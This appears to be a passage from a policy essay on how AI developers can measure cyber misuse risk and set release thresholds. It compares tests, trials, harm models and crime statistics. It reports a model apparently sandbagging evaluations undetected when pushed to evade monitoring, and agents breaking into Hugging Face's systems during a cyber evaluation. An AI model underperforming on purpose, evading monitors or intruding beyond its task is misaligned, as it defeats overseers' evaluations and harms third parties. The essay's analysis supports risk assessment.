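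Lukošiūtė and Swanda compare the field with research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people barely notice but a computer misidentifies them. More than 7,700 papers had discussed adversarial examples in image classification, but they found a striking lack of documented cases of criminals using the research's mathematical methods to cause harm. Attackers who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, such as wearing a mask.

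Lukošiūtė and Swanda's example from cybercrime is less convincing. They argue that AI seems to meet all the conditions for adoption in phishing, yet the FBI saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023 and APWG's count fell. They infer that writing the email was probably not what held phishers back. That may be true, but these counts can't establish it. APWG counts sites, and phishers can write better emails without setting up more sites. The FBI's count of phishing complaints is also a poor guide, because it later fell while reported losses rose sharply. Lukošiūtė and Swanda do acknowledge another possible explanation, that criminals were adopting AI gradually.

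Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested chatbots on 100 realistic questions from attackers, such as how to search a computer's memory for passwords. The models usually agreed to help but were only moderately accurate, and the pair judged the risk moderate. Their result fits RAND's later finding that chatbots did little to help novices with harder attacks. It is much weaker evidence about agents, which attackers such as GTG-1002 have since used to run most of an operation.

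Their general point holds despite these problems, and developers can act on part of it before release. They can measure the cost per success, since a lower cost is one reason to adopt a model. Irregular estimated that Astra's was about a third of Sol's, assuming the same price per token. Trials with novices can test ease of use, and evasion tests can show whether a model helps attackers hide. Astra was barely better than Sol at evasion. A company can only estimate in advance how many criminals will switch to its model, and the estimate will depend partly on what its competitors offer.

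### Thresholds in words and in expected harm

One argument for describing thresholds in words is that they can be applied quickly. OpenAI imposed restrictions within a few days of its first worrying results, which was too little time to recruit a panel of experts and estimate the annual harm from nine kinds of attack. Another argument is that the data for estimating risk are poor. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a risk threshold more directly measures what people care about, but considers it too difficult to apply reliably. A model's abilities are easier to test. The computing power used to train it is easier still to measure, but is a weaker guide to danger.

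A number can also seem more precise than it is. Suppose a company refuses to release any model that adds more than $500 million a year to expected harm. One expert's extreme estimate could push a panel's average over that limit even if every other estimate was well below it. This is a realistic worry because experts disagreed widely in SaferAI's risk estimates.

The main argument for numbers is accountability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that a company always accepts some level of risk, even if it doesn't state one. When the level is unstated, outsiders can only infer it from the company's safeguards, and they can't easily tell when the company starts to accept more risk. The reviewers found revisions that had weakened companies' commitments without a clear explanation.

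The reviewers want companies to state both how likely and how severe a harm is, which is more informative than a single figure for expected harm. Suppose one model would certainly add $50 million a year in small frauds, while another has a one in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a $50 billion attack. Both add $50 million a year in expected harm, but a company might reasonably release the first with better fraud monitoring and hold back the second until it had much stronger safeguards.

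The two approaches can work together. In the reviewers' scheme, a company decides how much risk it will accept, then uses a risk model to choose a test result that requires action. It also specifies in advance how well the safeguards must then perform. For example, it might decide that an AI model able to break into a hardened browser without help must have safeguards that stop 99.9% of attempts to use that ability. The company makes the slow, uncertain risk estimates before testing and can publish them for others to challenge. During testing, staff need only check the test result and the safeguards. The scheme's weak point is that nobody yet has good data linking test results to harm.

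### Which measures can trigger a decision

A measure can guide a release decision only if it is available in time and reflects the model in question. It should also be hard for an interested party to manipulate.

| Measure | When results arrive | What could distort them | Does it isolate one model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of ability or cost per success | Before release | Weak tools, small budgets, leaked answers, a model that underperforms on purpose | Yes, for ability |
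| Trials with people | Months later, unless planned well ahead | Unrepresentative volunteers or tasks | Yes |
| Models of expected harm | Before release | Choice of experts and assumptions | Only as an estimate |
| Counts of files, sites, families or CVEs | Weeks to a year after release | Changes in collection, definitions or sharing | No |
| Reported losses | Months to years after release | Changes in reporting, a few huge cases | No |

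Tests do best on timing, but a developer that wants a low score can get one by giving the model poor tools or too little time. A model could also deliberately do badly. Astra could do this in an evaluation without being noticed when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI points out that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, but the findings are still a good reason to have outsiders run tests and to investigate surprisingly low scores. Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has retired the two benchmarks it used for the High threshold because its models had become too good at them.

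Counts come too late almost by definition, because criminals can't use a model in attacks before they can get access to it. The pace of releases makes this worse. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, so October to December is the first full quarter in which it could have affected APWG's count, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out in the middle of that quarter. Kaspersky's annual figure to October 2026 will cover about ten months before Astra's release and eight weeks after it. The FBI's figure for losses in 2026 won't appear until 2027. None of these figures separates the effect of Astra from that of Claude, open-weight models or criminals who don't use AI.

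A rule based on counts would also hold developers responsible for changes they did not cause. If a developer had to pause releases whenever new malware rose by 20%, a gang could halt the release of a harmless model by giving every victim a different file. A dangerous model that helped intruders use stolen passwords would still pass, because the intruders may need no new malware.

After release, late evidence can still be useful. If many more flaws come under attack within days of disclosure, or losses in one category jump, a developer has reason to investigate whether its model is contributing. The developer's own records are better for this, since they show which model an attacker used and arrive almost immediately. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts drew on such records. They miss anyone the developer fails to catch and seldom show what happened to the victim, so investigators also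 need outside reports.

A single well-documented incident can be more useful than a large count. During a cyber evaluation in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could trace the harm directly to its agents, so it didn't need a statistical baseline. It paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger runs for longer while it set stricter requirements.

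A developer's options for acting on late evidence also depend on how it released the model. OpenAI can make Astra refuse more requests from suspicious accounts, or withdraw access altogether. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so it has to rely almost entirely on what it learned before release.
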